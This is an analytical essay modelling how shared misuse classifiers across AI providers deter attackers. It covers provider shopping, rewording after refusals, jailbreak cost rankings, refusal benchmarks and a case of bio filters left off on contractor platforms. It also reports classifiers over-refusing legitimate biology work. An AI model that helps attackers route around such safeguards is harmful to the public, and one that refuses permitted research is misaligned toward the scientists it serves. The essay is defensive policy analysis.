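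Penalties for blocked tries can do more than higher costs in general. Suppose that each blocked request costs the attacker an extra amount F, because the provider closes the account or reports the person to the police. A try is then worth making only if V(1 − cE) exceeds C + cEF, and the critical coverage becomes

c∗ = (1 − C/V)/(E(1 + F/V))

With V/C = 10 and E = 0.95, adding a penalty worth five tries lowers the adoption threshold from 95% to 63%. Providers without a classifier impose no penalty, but as long as attackers can't tell which providers have one, the risk of a penalty deters them from trying any.

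### Attackers with different motives

There is a sharp threshold only if all attackers stand to gain the same amount from an attack. Real attackers differ, so each gives up at a different level of coverage. *Attack, defense, and the market for protection* (Fabrizi, Lippert and Rodrigues-Neto, 2016) models attackers who have different amounts to gain and cannot see which defenders have bought protection. An attacker stays out if their gain is smaller than a measure of difficulty that is the same for all attackers. As more defenders buy protection, the difficulty rises and attackers gradually drop out.

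The same thing happens to the AI threshold. An attacker continues only if V/C is greater than 1/(1 − cE), so the protection at any coverage is the share of attackers whose V/C is below that number. Suppose that half of all attackers have a V/C above 2, a third have one above 3 and a tenth have one above 10. In general, a share 1/x of them have a V/C above x. The share who continue is then exactly 1 − cE, and

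P = cE

The steps have merged into the same straight line that describes people who try one random provider and give up, although the two groups behave differently. Finding that protection rises in proportion to coverage would therefore not be enough to tell whether attackers are casual or calculating.

With other mixtures of attackers, protection doesn't rise linearly with coverage. If strongly motivated attackers are rarer, so that a quarter have a V/C above 2 and only 1% have one above 10, then P is 1 − (1 − cE)². Half coverage with a perfect classifier then prevents 75% of attempts, which resembles vaccination. If strong motives are more common, with 71% of attackers above 2 and 32% above 10, then P is 1 − √(1 − cE), and the same coverage and classifier prevent 29%. The shape of the curve depends on how much different attackers want to succeed, which defenders can rarely observe.

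### When attackers can tell who is protected

All of these thresholds depend on attackers not knowing which targets are protected. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, shows that precautions thieves can see before choosing a house, such as iron bars on a window, send them to other houses, while a safe they cannot see until they are inside does not. If many households own safes, however, burglary pays less wherever a thief goes, and thieves do less of it. The reduction is gradual even though all the thieves in the model are alike, because each additional burglary is more taxing for a thief than the last. Hidden car trackers are a real example of a hidden precaution. As Ayres and Levitt note in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, criminals cannot determine in advance who has one.

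A misuse classifier is hidden at first, but attackers learn it is there from the first refusal, and they can also read about it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a public ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of defeating leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. They warned that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another.

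An attacker who knows which provider has no classifier needs only one try. That try is worth making whenever V is greater than C, at any level of coverage below 100%.

Many attackers know less than that at the start and learn as they go. With ten providers, perfect classifiers and V/C = 3, a blind attacker gives up when seven providers have a classifier. An attacker who crosses off each provider that refuses needs (n + 1)/(u + 1) tries on average, where n is the number of providers and u the number without a classifier. With three unguarded providers, that is 11/4, or 2.75 tries, which is still below V/C, so this attacker gives up only when an eighth provider adopts a classifier. For a single search, then, memory raises the threshold by one provider, and adoption can still deter the attacker.

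The protection is weaker when the attacker can return to an unprotected provider after finding it. Suppose that nine of the ten providers have adopted. Finding the tenth takes 5.5 tries on average, and the first success is worth 3C, so the attacker starts with a loss of 2.5C. Each later success at that provider takes one try and earns a profit of 2C, which puts the attacker ahead by the third success. A gang that needs fresh scam messages every week would accept that initial loss, and anyone it tells about the provider can skip the search.

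Criminals on the wider internet have a much harder search than someone looking for an unguarded AI model. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* considers a population in which one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal who needs one attack in 20 to pay off. That criminal must find a visible trait 500 times as common among the profitable victims as among everyone else. Few traits are that informative, so most of the profitable victims escape. The person looking for an unguarded model can test every provider, perhaps ten in all, in an afternoon. Florêncio and Herley's explanation for the scarcity of internet crime depends on easy victims being hard to find among many potential ones, and there are too few AI providers for that.

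Herley also limits the profit condition to attackers who want money, and notes that it constrains no one if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero. A group intent on mass murder may value success so highly that the price of a few hundred chatbot accounts is irrelevant. V/C is then very large, so c∗ approaches 1/E, and no level of coverage is enough unless the classifier never fails.

### An attacker who picks the most capable unguarded model

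Capability matters as well as protection, since a weak model without a classifier may be of no use to an attacker. Suppose that four models score 100, 95, 90 and 70 on some test of relevant ability, and that a model can give dangerous help only if it scores at least 80. These numbers are invented and don't show how far apart real models are. Suppose also that the classifier is perfect, and that the attacker knows every model's score, knows which models have a classifier, and uses the most capable one without.

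There are four ways in which three of the models could have a classifier:

| Models with a classifier | Share of models covered | Most capable model without one | Harmful attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 95 and 90 | 75% | 70 | All |
| 100, 95 and 70 | 75% | 90 | None |
| 100, 90 and 70 | 75% | 95 | None |
| 95, 90 and 70 | 75% | 100 | None |

Coverage is 75% in every row, yet the safeguard stops everything in the first row and nothing in the others. This is partly because the total includes the weakest model, which was never a source of dangerous help and doesn't belong there. Without it, coverage is 100% in the first row and two thirds in the rest, which removes the contradiction. Even so, against this attacker the classifier does no good until every model above the danger line has it.

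The sharp cutoff at 80 may make the rule look harsher than it is. A model's help may instead become more useful gradually, with the attacker's chance of causing harm proportional to the points the model scores above 80. The four models then count for 20, 15, 10 and 0. Guarding the best model forces the attacker to use the second best, which cuts the chance of harm by a quarter. Guarding the best two cuts it by half, and guarding the best three removes it. Partial adoption therefore helps if it starts with the best model. If the models scoring 95 and 90 adopt but the one scoring 100 does not, the attacker is no worse off.

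Imperfect classifiers complicate the attacker's choice of model. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, the attacker picks the target with the highest expected value, which is the value of success multiplied by its probability. This may not be the least protected target, since a bank with moderate defences may be more tempting than a corner shop with none. For a single try, a model scoring 100 behind a 95% classifier gives the attacker a one in twenty chance of help, so an unguarded model scoring 90 is the better choice unless the stronger model's help is worth more than 20 times as much. Above the danger line, the attacker will usually choose a slightly weaker model if it is unguarded. The unguarded model scoring 70 is below that line, so its help is worth nothing to the attacker.

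A knowledgeable user made this kind of switch, for a good purpose, after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the team first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers, but these models refused requests containing real attack material. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The episode is weak evidence about lone amateurs, who would lack the team's engineers and hardware. It does show that refusals by several hosted services did not stop a capable group once a good enough alternative existed.

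The table compares the curves for a perfect classifier. Coverage means the share of models above the danger line. The attacker in the fifth column either keeps trying until something works or doesn't start. The final column gives the share of infections that a perfect vaccine would prevent when R0 is 3.

| Coverage | One try | Three tries | Ten tries | Blind, stops if tries don't pay (V/C = 3) | Knows which models are unguarded | Vaccination (R0 = 3) |
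|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 42% | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the blind, calculating attacker produces a threshold below full coverage, and even that column lacks the early gains of vaccination.

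### A mixed population

Any real safeguard faces several of these attackers at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how one developer might allow for the mixture. It estimates annual risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker persists, so the paper averages it over attackers ranging from those who soon lose patience to those who carry on for months. In this model, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Someone who would have needed a month with an unguarded model needs that month plus the time added by refusals and account closures, and some people give up before they succeed.

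The same averaging works across providers, with tries in place of months. Suppose that 70% of attackers try once, 25% try three times, and 5% search until they have tested every provider. For a perfect classifier and any coverage below 100%, the searchers always find a gap, and

P = 0.7c + 0.25c³

At 90% coverage, this comes to 81%. Anyone judging the safeguard by the number of attempts it prevents would call it a success and see little reason to persuade the last provider to adopt it.

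The conclusion changes if persistent attackers are also more dangerous. Suppose attackers who try once each do 1 unit of harm if they succeed, those who try three times do 5, and searchers do 100. These weights are made up, but people willing to test every provider plausibly include most of those with a serious plan. If nobody were stopped, 100 attackers would cause 70 + 125 + 500 = 695 units of harm, 72% of it from the five searchers.

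| Coverage | Attempts prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 7% |
| 75% | 63% | 15% |
| 90% | 81% | 22% |
| 99% | 94% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 90% coverage the classifier stops four attempts in five but leaves almost four fifths of the harm. Clymer and colleagues' formula would not reflect this, because it applies one average damage figure to every successful attempt. That is reasonable for the case they considered, which was limited to novices with less than $30,000 to spend, but misleading when the population ranges from the idly curious to organised groups.

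Less lopsided weights would also matter. If the first two groups do equal harm per success, 90% coverage prevents less than half of the total harm once a searcher's success is more than about 13 times as harmful as theirs. That ratio seems easy to exceed for a biological attack. Harassment with fake images probably doesn't reach it, since a patient harasser does perhaps a few times the damage of a casual one, so the count of attempts is a fair guide there.

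The jump to 100% in the last row also depends on the classifier being perfect. If it blocks 95% of tries, a patient searcher gets through after 20 tries on average, even when every provider has adopted it. Full adoption then prevents 88% of attempts but only 25% of the harm, slightly less than a perfect classifier prevents at 99% coverage. Limiting the number of tries recovers much of the lost protection. If there are ten providers and each permanently excludes anyone it has refused, a searcher gets at most ten tries and fails 60% of the time. Universal adoption then prevents 68% of the harm, compared with 20% when nine of the ten providers take part.

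## Testing how much a shared classifier blocks

Most of the worked examples so far used a block rate, E, of 95%. To measure the real figure, a tester collects requests that experts consider dangerous, runs the classifier on them and measures the share it blocks. That share means little on its own, because a classifier that refused everything would block all of them. *RefusalBench* (2026), which put biology research prompts to 19 leading models, argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly. The tester therefore also runs the classifier on requests from people doing legitimate work to find the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses.

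A stricter setting usually raises both the block rate (the share of harmful requests refused) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests refused). Refusing requests at random would make the two rates equal, so a classifier is better than chance only to the extent that its block rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

Because dangerous requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests would be legitimate.

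### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

One of the best published results for a classifier that providers might share comes from one that detects nuclear weapons development. Anthropic developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, and announced it in August 2025. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the work. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from this list. The company couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning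 AI talk*.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts, so if h is the dangerous share of the prompts, 0.052h = 0.038 and h is about 73%. That means about 220 of the 300 prompts were dangerous and about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms never happen. At 95% confidence, no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, which in the example above would mean about 37,000 refusals of harmless requests instead of 10,000. The detection rate is uncertain too, with a range of about 91% to 97%. Both ranges account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for the difference between artificial prompts and those of real users, or for Anthropic having refined the classifier over several rounds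 of such tests.

The classifier did raise false alarms in use. Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, and it flagged some harmless conversations about the news when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

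The 94.8% detection rate is probably higher than the E that belongs in the protection formulas, because the test used fixed prompts, whereas a determined person rewords a request after a refusal. If the classifier monitored only half of all conversations, it would detect about 47% of dangerous requests of the kind tested.

A classifier with a high E may also prevent little harm if the model can't give much dangerous help anyway. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), on nuclear security, reports that an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not knowledge.

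Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and invited other leading companies to build similar safeguards. As of early December 2026, no other provider appears to have announced that it uses the classifier. The Forum's January update links to it as an example of what a developer could do and names no adopter. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody has adopted it, since providers may prefer to keep their defences quiet and the Forum publishes nuclear-related material only after careful review (Frontier Model Forum, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*). The government's role in the partnership has also been in doubt since President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with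 the company.

### Six open classifiers on biology tasks

In August 2026, LatchBio, a San Francisco company that makes software for biologists, reported a much less encouraging test. The French developer Mistral had just released a classifier, Shieldstral, without saying how well it handled biological threats. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* compares Shieldstral with five other classifiers that anyone can download.

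The tasks came from a larger test that LatchBio had developed with the company American Wetware. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks written by 14 specialists, of which 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 are fictional projects that conceal a hazard. The routine tasks often sound alarming and the hazardous ones look ordinary, so a classifier that reacts to vocabulary will do badly on both. For the classifier test, LatchBio used 40 routine tasks and 33 hazardous ones, ran each classifier three times on every task and took the majority verdict.

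| Classifier | Threats caught | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

The remaining two, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, refused 35% and 28% of the legitimate tasks. Only Llama Guard 4 clearly beat the weighted coin, by 21 percentage points. Shieldstral did worse than chance. In LatchBio's comparison, it usually scored a random legitimate task as more dangerous than a random threat, so no cutoff could have made it useful here.

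Llama Guard 4 caught 25 of 33 threats (76%), but with so few tasks the true rate could be from about 59% to 87%. It also seems to have caught them for the wrong reason. Over the repeated runs, its category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and three times on threats. It caught the threats under a category meant for the abuse of computer code, so the rate might not hold for threats in another form.

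If every provider relied on a classifier with E = 0.76 and attempts were independent, it would stop 44% of attackers who try three times and 6% of those who try ten times. It would also refuse more than half of the work of any laboratory whose requests resembled LatchBio's routine tasks.

LatchBio tested the classifiers alone, so these results don't measure the protection on any provider's service, where a model may also have refusal training, a check on its answers and probes. Most of the six are general filters for harmful content, and only Llama Guard 4's list of categories mentions biological weapons. LatchBio could give two of the others a written biosecurity policy to apply, but the rest used their own categories. The classifiers also had to process raw biological data without any tools for analysing it, and WildGuard sometimes responded with repeated nonsense. LatchBio runs a biosecurity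 programme, described in *Latch Biosecurity*, and helped write the tasks, so it has some interest in finding that existing tools fall short.

Specialists built the nuclear classifier for its subject and tested it on clear examples, whereas Llama Guard 4 is a general product tested on tasks meant to mislead it. Their scores, 94.8% and 76%, therefore can't be compared directly. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the classifier and how much from the test would require running a purpose-built biology classifier, alone, on hidden-hazard tasks like LatchBio's.

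Estimates of how often safeguards refuse harmless requests vary just as much with the choice of requests. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%, whereas some of the hosted systems that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused most of the routine tasks. SecureBio found that the questions models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous areas of knowledge. These refusals therefore mainly affect specialists, and a provider that averages over all its users may barely notice them.

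After release, providers can reduce how many harmless requests they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an update in August, the service handed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. To tell whether the classifier had become more accurate or only more lenient, one would need its block rate before and after the update. Sometimes a company blocks harmless requests deliberately. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic accepts blocking some harmless cybersecurity uses in return for a wider safety margin.

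### Turning delay into a risk estimate

A block rate describes a single request, but someone with a serious plan may need dozens of answers over several weeks. The risk model of Clymer and colleagues, described earlier, instead uses how long the safeguards delay such a person. They built the model for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. They estimate the delay from an experiment.

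In the experiment, experts write a representative set of dangerous requests. The developer pays skilled testers to get as many as possible answered despite the safeguards, and records how long each tester takes. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer instead gives them a time penalty based on how long a separate team needs to get around a ban. The resulting curve gives the delay for any number of answered requests.

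Suppose an attacker makes q requests a day, so that r answers from an unguarded model take r/q days. Let w(r) be the number of days the safeguards add. If p₀(t) is the chance of carrying out the attack after t days with the unguarded model, and p₁(t) the chance with the guarded one, then

p₁(r/q + w(r)) = p₀(r/q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The yearly risk formula given earlier uses p₁, averaged over attackers' patience, as the chance of success.

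Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers make ten attempts a year, and each has a 10% chance of success once the attacker has 60 answers and no chance before that. At two requests a day, an unguarded model supplies the answers in 30 days. If half of the attackers persist that long, there are 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successes a year. If safeguards add a day per answer, the work takes 90 days. If only one attacker in ten persists that long, there are 0.1 successes a year, so the safeguards have prevented 80% of them. That figure depends as much on the attackers' patience as on the classifier, and Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

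Their equations have no term for switching providers. They assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer to get answers. When another model is available, the delay is the shorter of w(r) and the time it takes to switch. If an equally capable unguarded model takes two days to find and set up, the work in the example takes 32 days instead of 90, and the number of successes stays close to 0.5.

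A developer could instead count other companies' models as part of the existing risk, which Clymer and colleagues subtract to find how much risk one assistant adds. But if two unguarded models are equally capable, removing either one leaves attackers with the other. Each developer would then conclude that its own model adds almost nothing, even though attackers would have neither model if both companies withdrew theirs.

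### One common classifier or ten separate ones

Suppose ten providers each have a classifier with E = 0.95, and someone sends the same dangerous request to all ten. If the classifiers fail independently, the chance that at least one lets the request through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten run the same classifier with the same setting, they all block the request or all let it through, so that chance is 5%.

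If a common classifier misses five of a hundred different dangerous requests, it misses the same five at every provider. Ten separate classifiers that each miss five will mostly miss different ones, so about 40 of the hundred get through somewhere. The formula (cE)^k assumes independence, so it understates how well a common classifier protects against someone who repeats one request.

Separately built classifiers are unlikely to fail independently, though. In LatchBio's test, four of the legitimate tasks were each refused by five of the six classifiers. If the classifiers had made mistakes independently at the rates LatchBio measured, that would have happened with about one task at most. Wintermute and colleagues found that the hosted systems that refused more routine work also refused more of the threats, with a correlation of 0.91, and they suspect that all of them react to the same surface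 wording. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated one family of models also worked on others. If half of each classifier's misses are requests that all ten miss, the chance of getting through falls from 40% to 25%.

A shared classifier loses some of its advantage when the attacker rewords the request. If ten rewordings count as ten independent tries, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets past a shared classifier, and sending them to more providers doesn't raise that chance. Against ten separate classifiers, the same ten rewordings amount to a hundred tries, and at least one almost certainly succeeds.

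The usual objection to a common classifier is that a single flaw exposes every provider to misuse at once. The table compares the chances of success for someone who tries all ten providers, including when a flaw has completely disabled one classifier. In the last row, each provider runs the common classifier plus one of its own, and the classifiers all fail independently.

| Arrangement | One request | Ten rewordings | One request, with one classifier disabled |
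|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate classifiers, independent failures | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Ten separate classifiers, half of misses in common | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| One common classifier | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| Common classifier plus ten separate ones | 2% | 18% | 40% if it is the common one, 5% if not |

Someone who needs only one source of help gains nothing from a second open provider, so the comparison depends on how much of the time at least one is open. Suppose each classifier has an unrepaired flaw 5% of the time. Ten providers sharing one classifier would all be open on about 18 days a year, whereas with ten separate classifiers whose flaws appear independently, at least one provider would be open on about 146 days. The shared classifier would have to be open eight times as often to be equally bad. People would probably find more flaws in it than in any single separate classifier, because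 everyone looking for flaws would be working on the same target and a discovery would open ten services, but nobody has measured whether they would find eight times as many.

The objection is stronger for harms that depend on volume, such as scam messages. If every service were open on the same eighteen days, scams could overwhelm banks and police in a way they would not if only one service were open at a time. But scammers who quickly move to whichever service is open would still do more damage over the year with ten separate classifiers than with one shared classifier.

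A flaw in a shared classifier also needs to be repaired only once. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government testers found flaws in the company's classifiers before and after release, and how its engineers then repaired them. Few providers could arrange testing of that quality, but all would benefit from it if they used the same classifier. If the classifier runs as a central service, a repair reaches every provider at once. If each provider runs its own copy, attackers can exploit the flaw until the last provider installs the update.

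How quickly a developer must fix a jailbreak depends on how long attackers need to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all of a model's safeguards. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the chosen limit because attackers still had a lot of work left, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. They note that a month is too slow for harm that someone can do in days. Their simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which is less plausible when the same jailbreak works on every service.

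The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A biologist whose legitimate request is refused by one provider can now try another, as an attacker can. If ten providers used separate classifiers, each wrongly refusing 5% of legitimate requests independently, almost no one would be refused by all ten. If they shared one classifier with the same error rate, every provider would refuse the same 5%. Refusals rise further if each provider also runs its own classifier. When the shared classifier and the provider's own each refuse 1% of harmless requests, the provider refuses up to 2%.

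## Counting coverage: which providers matter and how long the benefit lasts

The protection formulas multiply the block rate, E, by coverage, c. Counting companies, users or requests can give very different values for coverage, and all three can be far from the correct value for the formulas, so a list of who has installed the safeguard is not enough to measure it.

Counting companies gives a start-up with a weak model the same weight as a leading developer. It also treats each company as a single unit, although most sell several models and may guard only some of them. Counting users or traffic fails too, because nearly all users have no interest in weapons, and their choice of chatbot is weak evidence of where an attacker would go. A service that handles 1% of the world's requests could receive most of the dangerous ones once the larger services refuse them.

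The useful count includes only routes to models capable enough to help, and weights each route by how easily attackers can reach it. Let a route's weight be the probability that an attacker's next try goes there. A free chatbot has a high weight, and a model that runs only on a rack of specialised chips has a low one. Then

c = (total weight of capable routes with the safeguard) / (total weight of all capable routes)

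Here is an invented market with five providers.

| Provider | Share of users | Capable enough to help? | Classifier? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| B | 25% | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| C | 10% | No | Yes | Not counted |
| D | 4% | No | Yes | Not counted |
| E | 1% | Yes | No | 0.3 |

The classifier covers 80% of companies and 99% of users, but c is only 70%. With a block rate of 95% and an attacker who tries three times, the classifier prevents 29% of attempts. Using the share of companies in place of c would give 44%, and using the share of users would give 83%.

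If providers' block rates differ, the weighted average of those rates replaces the product cE. For example, if B's classifier blocks only 60% of dangerous requests, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.56, and protection against three tries falls to 18%.

The weights describe attackers who don't yet know which providers are guarded. As these attackers are refused, they move to provider E, and its weight grows. For an attacker who knows about E from the start, c makes no difference at any level below 100%, as in the earlier example of four models, but how hard E is to reach still matters.

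### How 52 models answer dangerous biology questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest public measurement of which models refuse dangerous biology questions. It tested 52 models from ten developers, six Western and four Chinese, on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and every prompt passed three rounds of expert review.

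The prompts form three sets. The first contains 249 requests for the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone. The second contains 149 requests about research that has legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm. Models should refuse these requests from the general public, though a provider might answer them for scientists whose identity it has verified. The remaining 144 prompts are harmless and models should answer them, but many are deliberately close to the boundary.

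Each model received each prompt ten times, as a single message with no attempt at persuasion. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter stopped it or if the answer left out what the prompt asked for. A jury of three smaller AI models judged the written answers and agreed in about 96% of cases. The results therefore cover the whole service a paying developer would use, including the model's refusal training, whereas LatchBio had tested only classifiers.

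The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 prompts in the first two sets. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%. OpenAI's recent full-size models and xAI's Grok reasoning models mostly refused between 65% and 80%, while the three Mistral models refused about 10%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, followed by the smaller GPT-oss model at 37.1% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 at 33.4%.

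The differences within one company were almost as large. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused 41.1%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's decision to put its strongest protections on its most capable models. The policy is reasonable if the weaker models can't give much dangerous help, but it means that Anthropic's adoption of a safeguard doesn't cover every model it offers.

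Scores also changed within weeks. The team tested one leading model from each of four developers in May and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but by July almost all did, so Google had evidently added or switched on such a filter. The filter had little effect on legitimate users, since all four models' scores on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two points. The two declines show that coverage can fall without any provider announcing that it has dropped a safeguard.

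Refusal rates alone don't show which models to count. That also depends on how capable each model is and how capable a model must be to pose a danger. Nobody has settled the second point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, generating protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Yet in a randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues cite, models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage at virology-related laboratory tasks. So many participants failed to complete the work, with or without AI, that the trial could have missed a real effect.

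For now, developers set their own thresholds. Anthropic applies safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 as a model that could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI places GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below Google's critical level but still added precautions.

There is no agreed cutoff, so it makes sense to try several. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. The table shows that index beside the refusal rates, using the July figure where there is one. The index doesn't measure biology in particular, so it is a rough guide to dangerous ability.

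| Model | Open-weight? | General capability (index) | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 158 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 157 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 156 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 153 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 152 | Under 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 143 | 41% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Yes | 141 | 47% |

The open-weight model that refuses the most is also the weakest in the table. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores within a point of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the index but refuses less than a third as often. If the danger line were at 155 and attackers chose evenly among the models above it, those models would refuse 74% of requests on average, and the least strict would refuse about half. With the line at 150, the average falls only to about 70%, but the least strict model refuses under 30%. The index is uncertain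 by several points either way, so nobody can say with confidence which side of such a line Kimi K2.6 is on.

Marshall and colleagues also calculated how many dangerous prompts someone could get answered by taking each one to whichever model would answer it, which they call model shopping. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. All 52 models refused the remaining ten.

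Combining models helps so little because their refusals overlap. A strict model tends to refuse nearly everything that a lenient one refuses. The four leading models retested in July show the same pattern. If they had refused independently at their measured rates, at least one of them would have answered about 75% of the dangerous prompts. Together they answered about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. The most lenient model accounted for most of the answered prompts, as the weakest-link rule would suggest.

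The models also tend to miss the same dangerous prompts. One theme, which the paper does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Coverage for that subject was close to zero, even among providers that guarded everything else well. Any figure for c should therefore specify the subject it applies to.

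BioTIER measures whether models refuse plain requests. It doesn't test rephrasing over several messages, other languages or jailbreaks, so a model can score high and still have weak resistance to a determined user. Timm and colleagues' hundredfold range of costs shows how widely that resistance varies between leading models. BioTIER also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would score as badly as one that gave accurate ones. For this reason, BioTIER presents its results as an upper limit on the information people can get. Its refusal rates are a fair estimate of protection against casual attackers who give up after one refusal.

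### A gap inside a provider that had adopted

Even a provider with a strong classifier may not run it on every route. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes such a case, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. The company first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

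About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had recruited and vetted these people, and the risk report acknowledges that many vendors' checks could not have kept out even the less capable kind of attacker that the classifiers are meant to stop. Before April 2026, one of the vendors could probably have hired such an attacker.

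The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had to go back to the raw transcripts and use Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors and staff had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so the developer can fix it.

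The search found only 62 transcripts in 133 million exchanges, which doesn't suggest that anyone exploited the gap on a large scale. But like any classifier, the search could count only what the reviewing model detected. It also couldn't show what an attacker would have done with more time.

How much this gap lowered coverage depends on the weight one gives the route. Getting a contractor's job takes more effort than opening a chatbot account, and an applicant could not have known that the filters were off, so the weight was small for someone choosing blindly. It would have been much larger for anyone who got in, noticed that the model answered freely and told others. The share of traffic doesn't reflect this, because it would be the same whether the unfiltered exchanges came from a closed group of trusted staff or from strangers whom nobody had properly checked.

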